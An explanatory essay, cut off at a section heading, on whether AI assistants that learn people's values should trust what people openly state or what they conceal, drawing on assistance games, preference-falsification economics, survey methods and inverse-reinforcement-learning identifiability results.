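# Whether Curated Self-Presentation or Concealed Inclinations Count as a Person's Values

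## What the question is and why AI systems face it

People voice some wishes and opinions and keep others back depending on the audience, so an employer and a close friend see different versions of them. An AI system that serves a person's values has to learn them from what the person says and does, so it learns from material the person has already edited. The attitudes and wishes that someone chooses to show a given audience are their curated self-presentation. A desire, feeling or attitude that they have but do not show is a concealed inclination, whether or not they approve of it. When a person's self-presentation conflicts with a concealed inclination, it is unclear which of them, if either, counts as the person's values, and what a system should do.

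Three invented people make the difficulty concrete.

Daniel is gay and privately sees nothing wrong with it. At work he says he disapproves of homosexuality, because he would lose his job if people found out he was gay. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, which means publicly expressing, under social pressure, a preference one does not hold. Ruth feels flashes of hostility towards immigrants. She rejects and suppresses the feeling, so she has what philosophers call a second-order desire, a desire about her own desires. Omar envies a friend, says nothing, and does not want the envy discussed.

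The three look alike from outside. Each presents one attitude but has another that conflicts with it, and each shows small signs of the hidden one. Daniel deletes a sentence from a draft, Ruth lingers over a hostile article, and Omar keeps looking up his friend's new job. Suppose they all use the same assistant, which picks their news and drafts their messages, and it is designed to find what people hide and treat that as what they really value.

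For Daniel, the rule gets the value right. A system that took what he professes at face value would conclude that he disapproves of people like himself, and would choose his reading and word his letters to match. For Ruth, the same rule gets the value backwards, because it encourages a hostility she is trying to overcome. The rule may be accurate about Omar's envy, but he wanted to avoid any remark about it, and it is far from clear that a pang of envy is a value at all.

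Believing whatever people show works no better as a general policy. It helps Ruth, fails Daniel and leaves Omar undisturbed. All three show the same outward pattern, so a rule based only on that pattern cannot treat them all well. The rule would also have to account for why the person hides something and what they think of it.

### Why following instructions does not avoid the problem

Developers have been moving away from systems that only do what people tell them to do, though such systems would seem to avoid this question. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision of the company's public description of how its models should behave. It explains the shift by saying that models now take more consequential actions, and that they need to understand human intentions and values to exercise judgment where instructions run out.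 Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, the corresponding document for the Claude models, likewise separates helpfulness from "naive instruction-following" and ties it to care for people's "deep interests and intentions".

Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example from the revised OpenAI document. A model that helps someone compare job offers may use a priority the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it makes the assumption visible and lets the person correct it. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz highlights another change, which is that the model should check with people when it expects that they might not endorse their own request on reflection.

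These policies are sensible for working hours, but they don't suit Daniel's situation. If an assistant had assumed he is gay and shown that assumption in a window his manager could see, it would have caused the harm he has arranged his working life to prevent.

### Value uncertainty and how it fails

Value uncertainty is one of the main technical proposals for systems that have to learn what people want. The system holds several hypotheses about what a person wants, rather than a fixed goal written in by its designers. It gives each hypothesis a probability and updates the probabilities based on what the person says and chooses. While it is unsure, it defers to the person by asking or waiting for permission.

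*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows why deferring to a human can be the best policy by the system's own standards. A robot is considering an action but does not know how much it is worth to a human. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the plan and let the human permit or stop it. Suppose the action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to her and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the robot announces the plan and she permits it only when it is good for her, the average rises to 6, because she stops the action when it would be worth −10.

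More generally, deferring beats acting at once by the expected harm it avoids (4 in the example) and beats switching off by the expected benefit it keeps (6). The robot's incentive to defer is the smaller of the two:

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) }

Here U is how much the action is worth to the human. If the human is rational, Δ is never negative, but it falls to zero as the robot becomes certain of U. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) concludes from this that an assistant should stay uncertain about a person's preferences and preserve ways for that person to redirect or stop it.

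Researchers call the general form of this set-up an assistance game, where the person and the assistant share a goal but only the person knows what it is. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a large one in the block-building game Minecraft. The assistant helped build a house without seeing the plan, which was one of more than 10<sup>400</sup> possibilities. In one episode it built the walls too high. When the player broke a single block, the assistant inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks. A simulated player completed about 80 per cent of the house with 158 building actions when assisted, and 71 per cent with 200 actions when alone. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) analyses a repeated game in which the human's preference is private and the assistant observes only the human's actions.

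A Minecraft player has no reason to hide the house, though. The methods do allow for human error, but error of a particular kind. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common model of choice in the field, Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice *c* depends on its expected utility:

P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)])

The parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero the choices are random, and as β grows they become close to perfect. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) uses a related model, which adds independent random noise with an average of zero to the person's utilities. This noise tends to cancel out as observations accumulate. Self-censorship (withholding or altering what one says or does because of how others may respond) can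 push every observation in the same direction, in which case the errors don't cancel out.

Invented numbers can illustrate how large this error gets. Suppose Daniel's assistant starts at even odds on whether he disapproves of homosexuality, and assumes that people's remarks independently match their views nine times in ten. Each disapproving remark then multiplies the odds that he really disapproves by nine, so after five remarks they are 59,049 to 1. But Daniel's job depends on those remarks, and he would have made all five whatever his view. The odds should have stayed even, because the remarks carried no information about what he thinks.

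The failure is hard to notice because Daniel keeps making the remarks that the system predicts. As the system becomes more certain, it loses its incentive to ask him anything, and asking might not help, because he would answer as he always does. The off-switch result depends on the human permitting an action only if it is good for her. If the assistant proposes to sign Daniel up for his employer's campaign against gay marriage, he may permit it only because refusing could expose him. The payoffs in the game don't include that risk.

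Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, examined wrong models of people more generally. With a correct model, the best system that infers preferences and acts on them never does worse on average than one that simply obeys. In their simulations, a system whose model lacked some of the features the person cared about obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than plain obedience. For one standard estimation method, misjudging how randomly the person acts did no harm, because it rescales the estimate without changing which action ranks best. Milli and colleagues were not studying self-censorship, but fear of an audience could plausibly be a missing feature. They also proposed testing for a wrong model by having the system obey the first several orders and checking how often its own estimate would have led it to do the same. Daniel would probably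 pass this test, because his professions are as consistent as a sincere person's would be.

More data of the same kind does not correct the estimate. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied systems that infer a demonstrator's goal from their behaviour. The error from limited data shrinks roughly as 1/n over n rounds of demonstrations, but a demonstrator who departs from the assumed model adds a further error proportional to the departure.

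The problem also arises outside assistance games. Most developers train chatbots partly on human ratings of their answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback). In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many such ratings express no settled preference. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Their diagnostics test mainly for inconsistency, on the principle that a genuine preference should hold steady over time and across rewordings. Such tests are a good way to find people who have no opinion, but someone who consistently conceals an opinion could do very well on them.

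A designer using value uncertainty can add the hypothesis "he says this out of fear". The system could then apply a correction to its estimate of a person's values, removing the presumed effect of self-censorship. This would improve the estimate for Daniel, but the same correction might count Ruth's suppressed hostility as one of her real values. The designer therefore needs an account of what the corrected estimate should represent.

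### What a system could align with

The philosopher Iason Gabriel sorted the candidates in a paper that separates several things people mean by aligning AI with "values". Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, lists six possible targets:

- instructions, or what the person tells the system to do;
- expressed intentions, or what the person means by the instruction;
- revealed preferences, or what the person's behaviour suggests they prefer;
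- informed preferences, or what they would want if they were rational and informed;
- interests, or what is objectively good for them;
- values, or what the system morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it.

Describing concealment requires two more terms. A stated preference, which Gabriel does not list separately, is what a person says they want. An endorsed value is something a person wants and, on reflection, approves of wanting, whether or not they say so publicly. Endorsed values overlap with Gabriel's informed preferences but differ from them, because a person can be well informed, reason well about how to get what they want, and still have a desire they wish they lacked.

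| | Daniel | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Draft a post backing my employer's policy" | "Give me balanced news on immigration" | "Write my friend a congratulations card" |
| Stated preference | Disapproves of homosexuality | Wishes immigrants well | Is happy for the friend |
| Revealed preference | Disapproval in public, the reverse in private | Lingers over hostile stories | Keeps checking on the friend's success |
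| Endorsed value | Sees nothing wrong in being gay | Goodwill towards immigrants | Wants the envy left alone; his view of the envy itself is unknown |

The distinction between stated and revealed preferences is different from the distinction between what people show and what they hide. Daniel performs in his public conduct as much as in his words, so a system that watched him only at work would find that his choices confirm his statements. He shows the value he endorses only when he thinks nobody is looking, whereas Ruth's unguarded choices go against the value she endorses.

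Gabriel raises practical doubts about the common view that behaviour is more trustworthy than words. Many different goals can explain the same behaviour, and choices reveal little about situations a person has rarely met, such as emergencies. The deeper objection is that it is unclear why revealed preferences should have any "weight or authority" over what an AI system ought to do. People choose things that harm them, for instance through ignorance or addiction. Some of their preferences concern how other people live, and some are malicious, like the kind Ruth could be feeding when she lingers over hostile stories. Drawing on the economist Amartya Sen, Gabriel adds that people who have had few opportunities may come to want less than they could reasonably hope for. After enough years in hiding, Daniel might stop wanting an open life, and then even his private choices would suggest contentment.

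None of this makes a person's statements authoritative. Gabriel notes that even clearly expressed intentions can be irrational, misinformed or unethical, and Daniel misstates his own view. Using informed preferences instead helps with ignorance and bad reasoning, but it requires applying what Gabriel calls a "corrective lens" to the preferences a system observes, and someone has to choose that lens. Even a good lens may leave Ruth's hostility in place, because on David Hume's view, cited by Gabriel, a person can have full information, reason soundly about means and still have any goal.

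Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see an earlier problem. They argue that people construct preferences out of reasons and values, which makes preferences a poor substitute for the values themselves. A utility score can record that Ruth spent four minutes on an article, but not that she thinks badly of having wanted to read it.

### Three separate questions

The rule "treat what they hide as what they value" runs together three questions that have different kinds of answer.

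Working out what a person is hiding depends on evidence, and this is where a system is most likely to fail Daniel. Anyone who knew what he privately thinks would have little doubt about where he stands, but a sincere colleague could produce the same record at work.

Ruth's case depends on whether her flashes of hostility are among her values. An assistant could measure them perfectly and be no closer to knowing whether they should count at all, because the disagreement is over what makes a desire a person's own.

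**May anyone infer it or use it?** Omar might agree, if pressed, that he envies his friend, and might even decide that the envy points to something he wants. He could still reasonably object to an assistant inferring this and bringing it up. The stakes are higher for Daniel. If an assistant correctly inferred his sexuality and his real opinion of it, and stored both in its memory to serve him better, his employer might one day read that record.

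## How self-censorship enters the record of what people want

Kuran built an economic model of the choice Daniel faces each time he speaks at work. In the model, whether an opinion reaches the record depends largely on factors unrelated to the opinion.

### Kuran's model

A person deciding what to say in public weighs three kinds of utility, according to Kuran's 1995 book as summarized by Rasmusen (1996) in *Review of Timur Kuran, Private Truths, Public Lies*. Intrinsic utility comes from the outcome the person wants, so it affects the decision only if speaking changes the outcome. Reputational utility comes from how other people respond to what the person says. Expressive utility comes from saying what one really thinks, so speaking falsely reduces it.

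An earlier version of the model, from Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, leaves out the outcome, because one voice among thousands barely affects it. Two terms remain:

V(y | x) = R(y) + N(y | x)

Here x is the person's private preference, the position they would take in a secret ballot, and y is the position they declare. R(y) is the payoff from being known to hold y. N(y | x) is the payoff from integrity, and it falls as y moves away from x.

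Suppose Daniel loses 3 in self-respect if he lies, but professing disapproval gains him 5 compared with being honest. His opinion would not change company policy, so the outcome effect is 0. Lying leaves him 2 better off, so he lies. Then a more tolerant manager arrives and the gain drops to 2. Lying would now leave him 1 worse off, so he tells the truth. His opinion is the same both times, but the record contains opposite statements.

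Setting the outcome effect to zero makes sense for a national election but much less sense for a small meeting, where, as Rasmusen points out, people know their votes may be decisive. If Daniel sat on a committee of five that was choosing the policy, and his honest vote was worth 4 to him through its effect on the result, honesty would be worth 7 against a reputational gain of 5, so he would speak up. But wanting to influence a result can also distort what people say. Someone who wants a modest change may demand a drastic one to pull the compromise their way, and then the record overstates their view even though no one was afraid.

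The reputational benefit of professing a view depends on what everyone else is saying, so a small event can change a whole group's record. For example, ten colleagues might all privately oppose a policy but profess support for it, each gaining one point for every other colleague who does the same. Each then gains 9 points, which is more than honesty is worth to any of them. For nine of them, honesty is worth 8.5, 7.5, 6.5 and so on down to 0.5 points. The tenth then finds a new job and says what she thinks. The others now gain only 8 points from lying, so the colleague who values honesty at 8.5 speaks too. That lowers the gain to 7, the colleague at 7.5 follows, and eventually all ten have spoken. A survey would have found unanimous support one week and unanimous opposition the next, although nobody changed their mind.

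Kuran used this mechanism to explain why revolutions take well-informed people by surprise. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Iranian monarchy fell, a CIA study concluded that the Shah's position was very secure. As late as spring 1978, the Shah's exiled opponent, Ayatollah Khomeini, privately doubted that the regime could be toppled.

The historical cases fit the model, but they are weak evidence for it, because a sudden reversal would look much the same if many people had changed their minds as events unfolded. Later testimony doesn't settle the matter, since by then people have reason to claim that they opposed the old regime all along. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, reviewing Kuran's *Private Truths, Public Lies* in The New Republic, quoted a Hungarian who remarked, a year after the country's revolution, that you could no longer find a Communist anywhere. Presumably some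 Hungarians had hidden their dissent before the revolution, while others were now hiding their old loyalty.

The same pressures shape what people do. Kuran (1990), in *Private and Public Preferences*, gives the example of a person who joins a riot against the government. His choice shows that he would rather join than stay out, but he may have joined only because he thought staying out was dangerous.

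Rasmusen notes that people also go along with others because they trust their judgment, as diners in a Korean restaurant might let one person order for the table, so agreement with a crowd isn't always falsification. Sunstein, following Kuran, adds that pressure can eventually change the private opinion too, since it is uncomfortable to keep believing something that everyone else finds offensive or stupid. Once that happens, the person no longer has a concealed opinion to uncover.

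Sunstein mainly objects to Kuran's habit of calling private preferences genuine and public ones false. Some racists are ashamed of their racism, and what they say in public may be closer to what they think is right. Kuran's secret-ballot definition partly answers this objection. Ruth would presumably vote for fair treatment of immigrants in a secret ballot as well as in an open one, so by that test she isn't falsifying her preferences, even though she conceals an inclination. Omar's envy is not a position that anyone could vote for. Kuran's model describes Daniel well, but it was not designed for cases like Ruth's and Omar's.

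### Measuring concealment in a group

To find concealment before the rewards shift, researchers need a way of asking that removes the reputational payoff. A list experiment does this inside an ordinary survey. Chupilkin (2026), in *Hidden Topics*, describes the procedure. Researchers divide respondents at random into two groups. The control group reads a list of harmless statements, and each person reports how many they agree with, without saying which. The treatment group reads the same list with one sensitive statement added. Because chance alone decided who went where, the two groups should agree with the harmless statements at about the same rate, and any difference in the average count comes from the sensitive one:

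τ = E[Y<sub>treatment</sub>] − E[Y<sub>control</sub>]

Suppose the control group averages 2.1 items and the treatment group averages 2.4. The difference is 0.3 items per person, so about 30 per cent of people hold the sensitive view. If only 15 per cent admit to it when an interviewer asks them directly, about half of those who hold the view are concealing it.

This is a rate for the group, and it doesn't show which individuals agree with the sensitive statement. Someone in the treatment group who answers "two" may agree with two harmless statements, or with one harmless statement and the sensitive one. People can answer honestly because nobody can tell which, but this also means their answers reveal nothing about any one of them. If Daniel took part in such a survey, his employer would learn roughly how many of its staff disagree with the policy, but his assistant would learn nothing about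 him. How a system that serves a single person could use a group rate is a separate problem.

The estimate is valid only if the added statement does not change how people answer the others and people count honestly. Anyone who agrees with all of the statements, or with none, also reveals their view of the sensitive one. The method is also imprecise. If individual counts in the example had a standard deviation of one item, then with 1,000 people in each group the 95 per cent interval around the 30 per cent estimate would run from about 21 to 39. If another 1,000 people answered the direct question, the interval around the 15-point gap would run from about 6 to 24 points.

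Social scientists have used list experiments to study racial prejudice, wartime sexual violence and support for armed groups, according to Chupilkin. The *‘preference falsification’ directory* on Gwern.net lists more recent experiments on Russian support for the war against Ukraine and on attitudes towards immigrants in Japan.

Chupilkin's own experiment used the AI models Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5 as respondents. Each model received each list 100 times with a sensitive statement and 100 times without it. The sensitive statements were that torture, mass surveillance, discrimination or a first nuclear strike "can sometimes be justified". Claude endorsed none of the four when asked for a plain yes or no, but its counts rose for all of them in the list format. GPT-5's counts rose only for mass surveillance, which it also endorsed when asked directly. Adding an obviously false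 statement, that the Sun rises in the west, did not raise any model's count, so the models were not just giving bigger numbers for longer lists.

Chupilkin reads the higher counts as hidden approval, but the design leaves room for doubt. The four baseline statements were two plain truths, such as that dolphins are mammals, and two plain falsehoods, such as that the Earth is flat. Any competent respondent agrees with exactly two of them, so a count of three reveals agreement with the sensitive statement. A respondent who noticed this would have no more privacy than if asked directly. The experiment shows that the format of a question changes people's answers, but it does not establish that their direct answers concealed anything.

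### Gaps between words and choices that have other causes

Researchers need no special technique to find a gap between what people say they want and what they choose. Two studies from 2026 show how often it would be wrong to conclude that people are concealing what they want and that their choices show who they really are.

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, asked 267 people to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, and then to write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them in future. The same people later made 13 new, similar choices. Ellis and Huang had one agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, predict each person's new choices from their past choices, and had another predict them from the written instructions only. The agent with the past choices was right 74 per cent of the time, the agent with the instructions 71 per cent, and an agent with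 no information about the person 65 per cent.

Hardly anyone has a reason to hide how they feel about small lotteries, and participants could earn more if the agent understood them. Their difficulty was largely in putting their preferences into words. Participants' instructions averaged 239 characters, while those Claude wrote from a person's 13 choices averaged 1,546. An agent using Claude's instructions was right 73 per cent of the time, statistically indistinguishable from the agent that saw the choices themselves. With instructions written by GPT-5.4, the agent was right only 71 per cent of the time.

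Some preferences are especially hard to describe. Many people prefer a certain prize to a gamble on a larger one, but switch to the gamble when the chance of winning falls by the same proportion in both options. This pattern, a version of the Allais paradox, violates the standard theory of rational choice under risk. To describe such a preference, a person has to explain how they treat certainty as well as how much they like money. Ellis and Huang tested for up to four reversals of this general kind. Each reversal a person showed was associated with a drop in accuracy of 4.1 points for the agent given their instructions and 2.6 points for the agent given their choices. Among people who showed none, the two agents did about equally well.

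A system that attributed the three-point gap to self-censorship would wrongly infer that people were hiding a taste for gambling. Asking people which source to trust might not help much either. Excluding ties, 56 per cent of participants handed their decisions to the agent that predicted them better, which is statistically no better than chance. When a person's words and past choices pointed to different lotteries and an agent had both, Claude followed the words 67 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 followed them 49 per cent of the time. Ellis and Huang think this difference reflects how the two companies train their models. If so, developers are already influencing whether agents favour people's words or their past choices, and few users would know it.

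The second study, *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), analysed PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 of the kind developers use to train chatbots. Its 1,396 participants first said how much they cared about qualities such as factual accuracy, safety and creativity, and then rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models. The feature most strongly associated with high ratings was length, which the survey had not asked about. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher on a 100-point scale. People who said they cared more about a quality did not reliably give higher ratings to responses that scored higher on a text-based measure of it.

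Participants perceived longer responses as more factual and informative, so those who said they valued facts but rewarded length may have been rewarding what looked to them like accuracy. The text-based measures were also crude: the one for factual content counted numbers and capitalised words. When Chen and colleagues replaced these measures with other participants' impressions of each model, people's stated priorities began to match their ratings. On average, the extra reward associated with caring more about a quality rose from 0.08 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, to 0.93. Much of the apparent inconsistency therefore depended on how the researchers had measured the qualities.

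Chen and colleagues learned more from people's specific requests than from their general priorities. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. But with a median of six conversations per person, the most useful kind of personal information improved predictions of which response someone would prefer by only 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 for a better model of people in general.

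Chen and colleagues consider four explanations for the mismatch: limited self-knowledge, poor measurement, the effects of averaging, and preferences that vary with the request. They do not include concealment, and PRISM would be poorly suited to detecting it, because a participant who exaggerated their concern for safety to seem responsible would produce the same numbers as one who sincerely misjudged how much they cared.

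### Whether people censor themselves less with a chatbot

Kuran's model gives some reason to expect people to be more honest with an AI system than with each other. A chatbot doesn't gossip or lose respect for anyone, so lying to it should do less to protect a person's reputation. But it may keep a transcript that other people may read later.

Some studies suggest that people open up to machines. A research note by Causal Map cites a 2014 experiment in which people who believed that a virtual interviewer was automated were less afraid to disclose things and tried less hard to make a good impression. The note also cites a 2025 study of hiring in which a chatbot's personality assessment was less prone to flattering answers than a conventional test, though with trade-offs in how well it predicted outcomes. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), most respondents said they were at least as comfortable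 discussing subjects such as crime and personal finances with an AI interviewer as with a human one. People who feel comfortable may still not be candid, however, and in the second of two surveys only six people said they were more comfortable with the AI.

*Disclose with Care* (2026) reports that people overshared in a chatbot interview on a sensitive topic. All 188 participants talked to a chatbot, so the experiment can't establish that they would have told a human less. After the interview, participants who could edit their transcripts with an AI's help left less identifying information in them. People had therefore said things in conversation that they were unwilling to leave on the record once they reviewed it.

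Other experiments point the opposite way. In *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026) asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation that led up to a question about seeing or hearing things that others don't. Average willingness to disclose private information was 4.78 with a doctor face to face, 4.23 with a doctor by computer and 3.85 with a chatbot. The difference between the chatbot and the doctor by computer was not statistically significant. That comparison is also weakened because people in the doctor-by-computer group mostly thought they had been chatting with a machine. Their average agreement with that statement was 5.12 out of 7, compared with 5.92 in the chatbot group. The firmer result is that people said they would tell a doctor in person more than they would type into a phone.

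How a chatbot is introduced also affects how much people disclose. Dolan (2025), in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, describes an experiment whose participants revealed more to a chatbot when the researchers presented it as a person. According to a comment in the Lifeboat Foundation's repost of the article, almost all of them knew it was a chatbot, so the introduction seems to have had an effect without deceiving them. In another experiment, with 334 participants, people who believed they were talking to an AI wrote shorter replies, which the researchers attributed to lower motivation, according to PsyPost's *Deceptive AI interactions can feel more deep and genuine*. A short reply may therefore reflect only low motivation, so the amount people write is a poor guide to how much they are hiding.

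People may also present themselves differently to an AI without hiding more or less overall. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) found that candidates present themselves as more analytical when an AI assesses them, because they believe it values analytical qualities. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) found, in five studies with a game about splitting money, that people also changed their behaviour when they knew it would train an AI system.

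These results are less contradictory than they look if the benefit to people's reputations depends on who they expect to read what they write. Omar might describe his envy to a chatbot at home because his friend will never read it. Daniel, using an assistant on his employer's account, has good reason to be as careful with it as he is with his manager. Their messages might be equally guarded or equally frank, and the text alone would not show an assistant who each of them expected to read it.

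## How a system would correct for self-censorship, and what the data cannot tell it

If an assistant knew who each person expected to read their words, it could compare what people tell different audiences, estimate how much the audience changes their answers, and subtract that effect. The arithmetic is easy, and it can give the right result for someone like Daniel.

### The simplest correction

Suppose a person rates options from 0 to 10, and gives lower ratings to things the audience dislikes:

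r = v − s × p

Here r is the rating the person reports, v is their private value for the option, p is the social pressure against it in that setting, and s is their sensitivity, or how many points they lower their rating for each unit of pressure. Rearranging gives the correction, v = r + s × p.

One rating isn't enough to use it. If Daniel, at work, gives 2 out of 10 to a plan to extend the company pension to same-sex partners, he could be a sincere opponent with a sensitivity of 0 or a supporter with a sensitivity of 5. A second rating, from an anonymous survey, helps. Set the pressure at 1 in public and 0 in the survey, and suppose he gives the plan 7 there. His sensitivity is the drop in the rating divided by the rise in pressure:

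s = (r<sub>anonymous</sub> − r<sub>public</sub>) / (p<sub>public</sub> − p<sub>anonymous</sub>) = (7 − 2) / (1 − 0) = 5

His private value comes out at 7. The assistant can then correct ratings he has given only at work. If he gave 3 to a fundraiser for gay teenagers, the corrected rating is 8.

This correction requires that the survey be free of pressure or that the assistant know how much pressure remains, and often neither is true. If Daniel suspected that his employer could trace his answers, and a fifth of the pressure remained, his true sensitivity would be 6.25 and his true private value 8.25. That suspicion is becoming more reasonable. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that identified users of the forum Hacker News, with high precision, from pseudonymous profiles and conversations. Anyone who knows this has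 a reason to be careful even under a false name.

People who apply the formula also usually assume that pressure makes people tone down their views. In the survey behind *Silence and Noise* (2026), social media users reported, on average, a gap between their private and public opinions and a pull towards conformity, but 29 per cent said they amplified their true opinions online. Someone who privately rates a policy 6 and posts as if it were a 9 has a negative sensitivity. An assistant with both ratings could work this out, but one that had only the post and used an average sensitivity from other people would adjust its estimate above 9 when it should lower it.

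Borrowing another person's sensitivity is risky for sincere people too. Daniel may have a colleague who rates the pension plan 2 and means it. If the assistant has never seen her anonymous answers and applies Daniel's sensitivity to her, it will wrongly record her as a supporter.

The person's opinion also has to stay the same between the two ratings, and the question has to mean the same thing both times. The lottery experiment by Ellis and Huang showed that people's answers can differ even when they have nothing to hide. Finally, the effect has to be proportional to the pressure. A setting with half the pressure, such as a chat with one trusted colleague, should produce a rating of 4.5. If Daniel gives 7 there too, the effect is not proportional, and he probably hides his view only from people who could hurt him.

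A designer can check many of these assumptions, at least roughly, by repeating questions and adding settings. But the formula also assumes that the rating a person gives under no pressure is what they value, and more ratings cannot test that.

### Two models that fit the same ratings

Suppose a person rates an option 2 in public and 7 anonymously, and we know nothing else about them. One possible explanation is the model above, in which their value is 7 and self-censorship lowers the rating they give by up to 5 points as the pressure rises.

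r = 7 − 5p

On the other model, the value is 2. The person is tempted by the option, and the temptation adds up to 5 points as the pressure falls away:

r = 2 + 5(1 − p)

Multiplying out the second equation gives 7 − 5p, which is the first equation. The two models therefore predict the same rating at every level of pressure, so collecting more ratings from the person could not distinguish them. A model with a value of 4, where the audience takes off 2 points and temptation adds 3, would fit equally well. The data fix the gap at 5 points but don't determine which end of it, if either, is the value.

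The temptation model is reasonable because being watched often helps people do what they want to do. That is why some people who are trying to stop smoking tell their friends. A smoker who rates a cigarette 2 in front of those friends and 7 when alone may well say that the 2 is her real view.

Daniel's ratings of the pension plan fit the censorship model. Ruth could give the same ratings to a website hostile to immigrants, a 2 in company and a 7 when she is alone and tired. By her own account, the 2 is right. If the assistant treated the models as equally likely and averaged them, it would value the option at 4.5, which is wrong for both people.

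Bayesian updating doesn't help either, because each rating is equally likely under both models. If the assistant starts at nine to one in favour of the censorship model, it will still be at nine to one after years of ratings. The designer chose those starting odds, and so has in effect decided the question.

Looking at other kinds of behaviour, such as blocking websites, doesn't reliably separate the two. If Ruth installs a blocker for the hostile website one calm Sunday morning, that looks like good evidence that she doesn't want to read it. But Daniel might block gay news sites on his laptop because he is afraid of someone seeing them. To read Ruth's blocker as an expression of her values and Daniel's as an expression of fear, the assistant needs a view about which decisions reflect a person's values, so the same difficulty applies to the decision to block a site.

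### Why simpler explanations do not settle it

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann proved a much more general result. They split a person into two parts. A reward function scores every action in every situation by how much the person wants it. A planner, which includes all the person's biases and lapses, turns those wants into behaviour. Together the two produce a policy, which is what the person does in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann then assume the observer knows the complete policy, so that watching the person for longer would add nothing, and ask which combinations of reward function and planner could have produced it.

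Any reward function, meaning any set of wants, could have produced the observed behaviour if paired with the right planner. The proof is short, since one such planner ignores the wants and outputs the behaviour anyway.

Scientists face this kind of problem all the time and usually get out of it by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation (its Kolmogorov complexity), and they show that three absurd or "degenerate" explanations are about as short as any explanation can be. Applied to Daniel, who professes disapproval at work and drops it at home, they look like this:

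- Daniel wants nothing. Every action scores 0, and he behaves as he does regardless.
- Daniel wants exactly what he does. Whatever he does in each situation scores 1, everything else scores 0, and he always picks the highest score. Professing disapproval at work is as much his goal as being himself at home.
- Daniel wants the reverse of everything he does. Each thing he does scores −1, everything else scores 0, and he unfailingly picks the worst option.

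These explanations are short because each consists of the policy plus a few lines of code. Any explanation has to contain enough information to generate the policy, so none can be much shorter than that. The explanation most people would give, that Daniel wants to live openly but fears for his job, probably takes more code because it has to specify how strong the fear is in front of each person, when it makes him misjudge the danger, and similar details for every other bias he has. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this explanation is longer but don't prove it. The whole result also assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest.

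Even a system that finds the sensible explanation cannot use simplicity to choose between it and its reverse. If every want is reversed, and the planner is also reversed so that it pursues the opposite of whatever it is given, the program produces the same behaviour and is nearly the same length. Daniel would then want to be exposed and dismissed, but would always act to prevent it.

Armstrong compares this with physics in a later post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*. One could claim that invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment would count against this claim, but that hardly matters, because engineers would build the same things whichever theory they believed. Explanations of behaviour are different, because a system acts on the wants it infers, not on its predictions. In an example from a reader's comment under the post,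 one system might conclude that a man doesn't really want his daily coffee and drinks it out of weakness, while another might conclude that he really wants heroin, since he would seek it out if he tried it, and that his failure to try it is a mistake. Both systems could predict his behaviour perfectly, but they would do very different things for him.

No engineer would accept the claim that Daniel wants nothing, so the degenerate explanations are mainly useful for showing that the data and a preference for simplicity are not enough to rule them out. The choice between 2 and 7 is a more practical problem, because both models are short and both are sometimes true.

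The system must add to the data what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, a belief about which wants are likely, or about what counts as acting sensibly on them, that cannot be deduced from observation. Examples include "people's secret ballots show what they value" and "people value what they approve of on reflection." Humans need such assumptions as much as machines do. People constantly judge that a friend is acting against his own interests, and they often agree with each other about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn by observation.

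If each person supplied the assumption by saying which of their own actions were mistakes, someone would still have to decide which of those judgments to use. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that these judgments also change, with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

Their theorem applies only to a system that has to learn both what a person wants and how that person turns wants into decisions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which surveys the mathematics of inferring goals from behaviour, contrasts this with work that fixes the model of the person's decisions in advance. Observing people in several environments can then narrow down what they want. Comparing public and anonymous ratings works this way. A designer who has already decided that anonymity reveals values can estimate Daniel's values quite well, but will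 conclude just as confidently, by the same method, that Ruth values hostility.

#### Looking inside the decision

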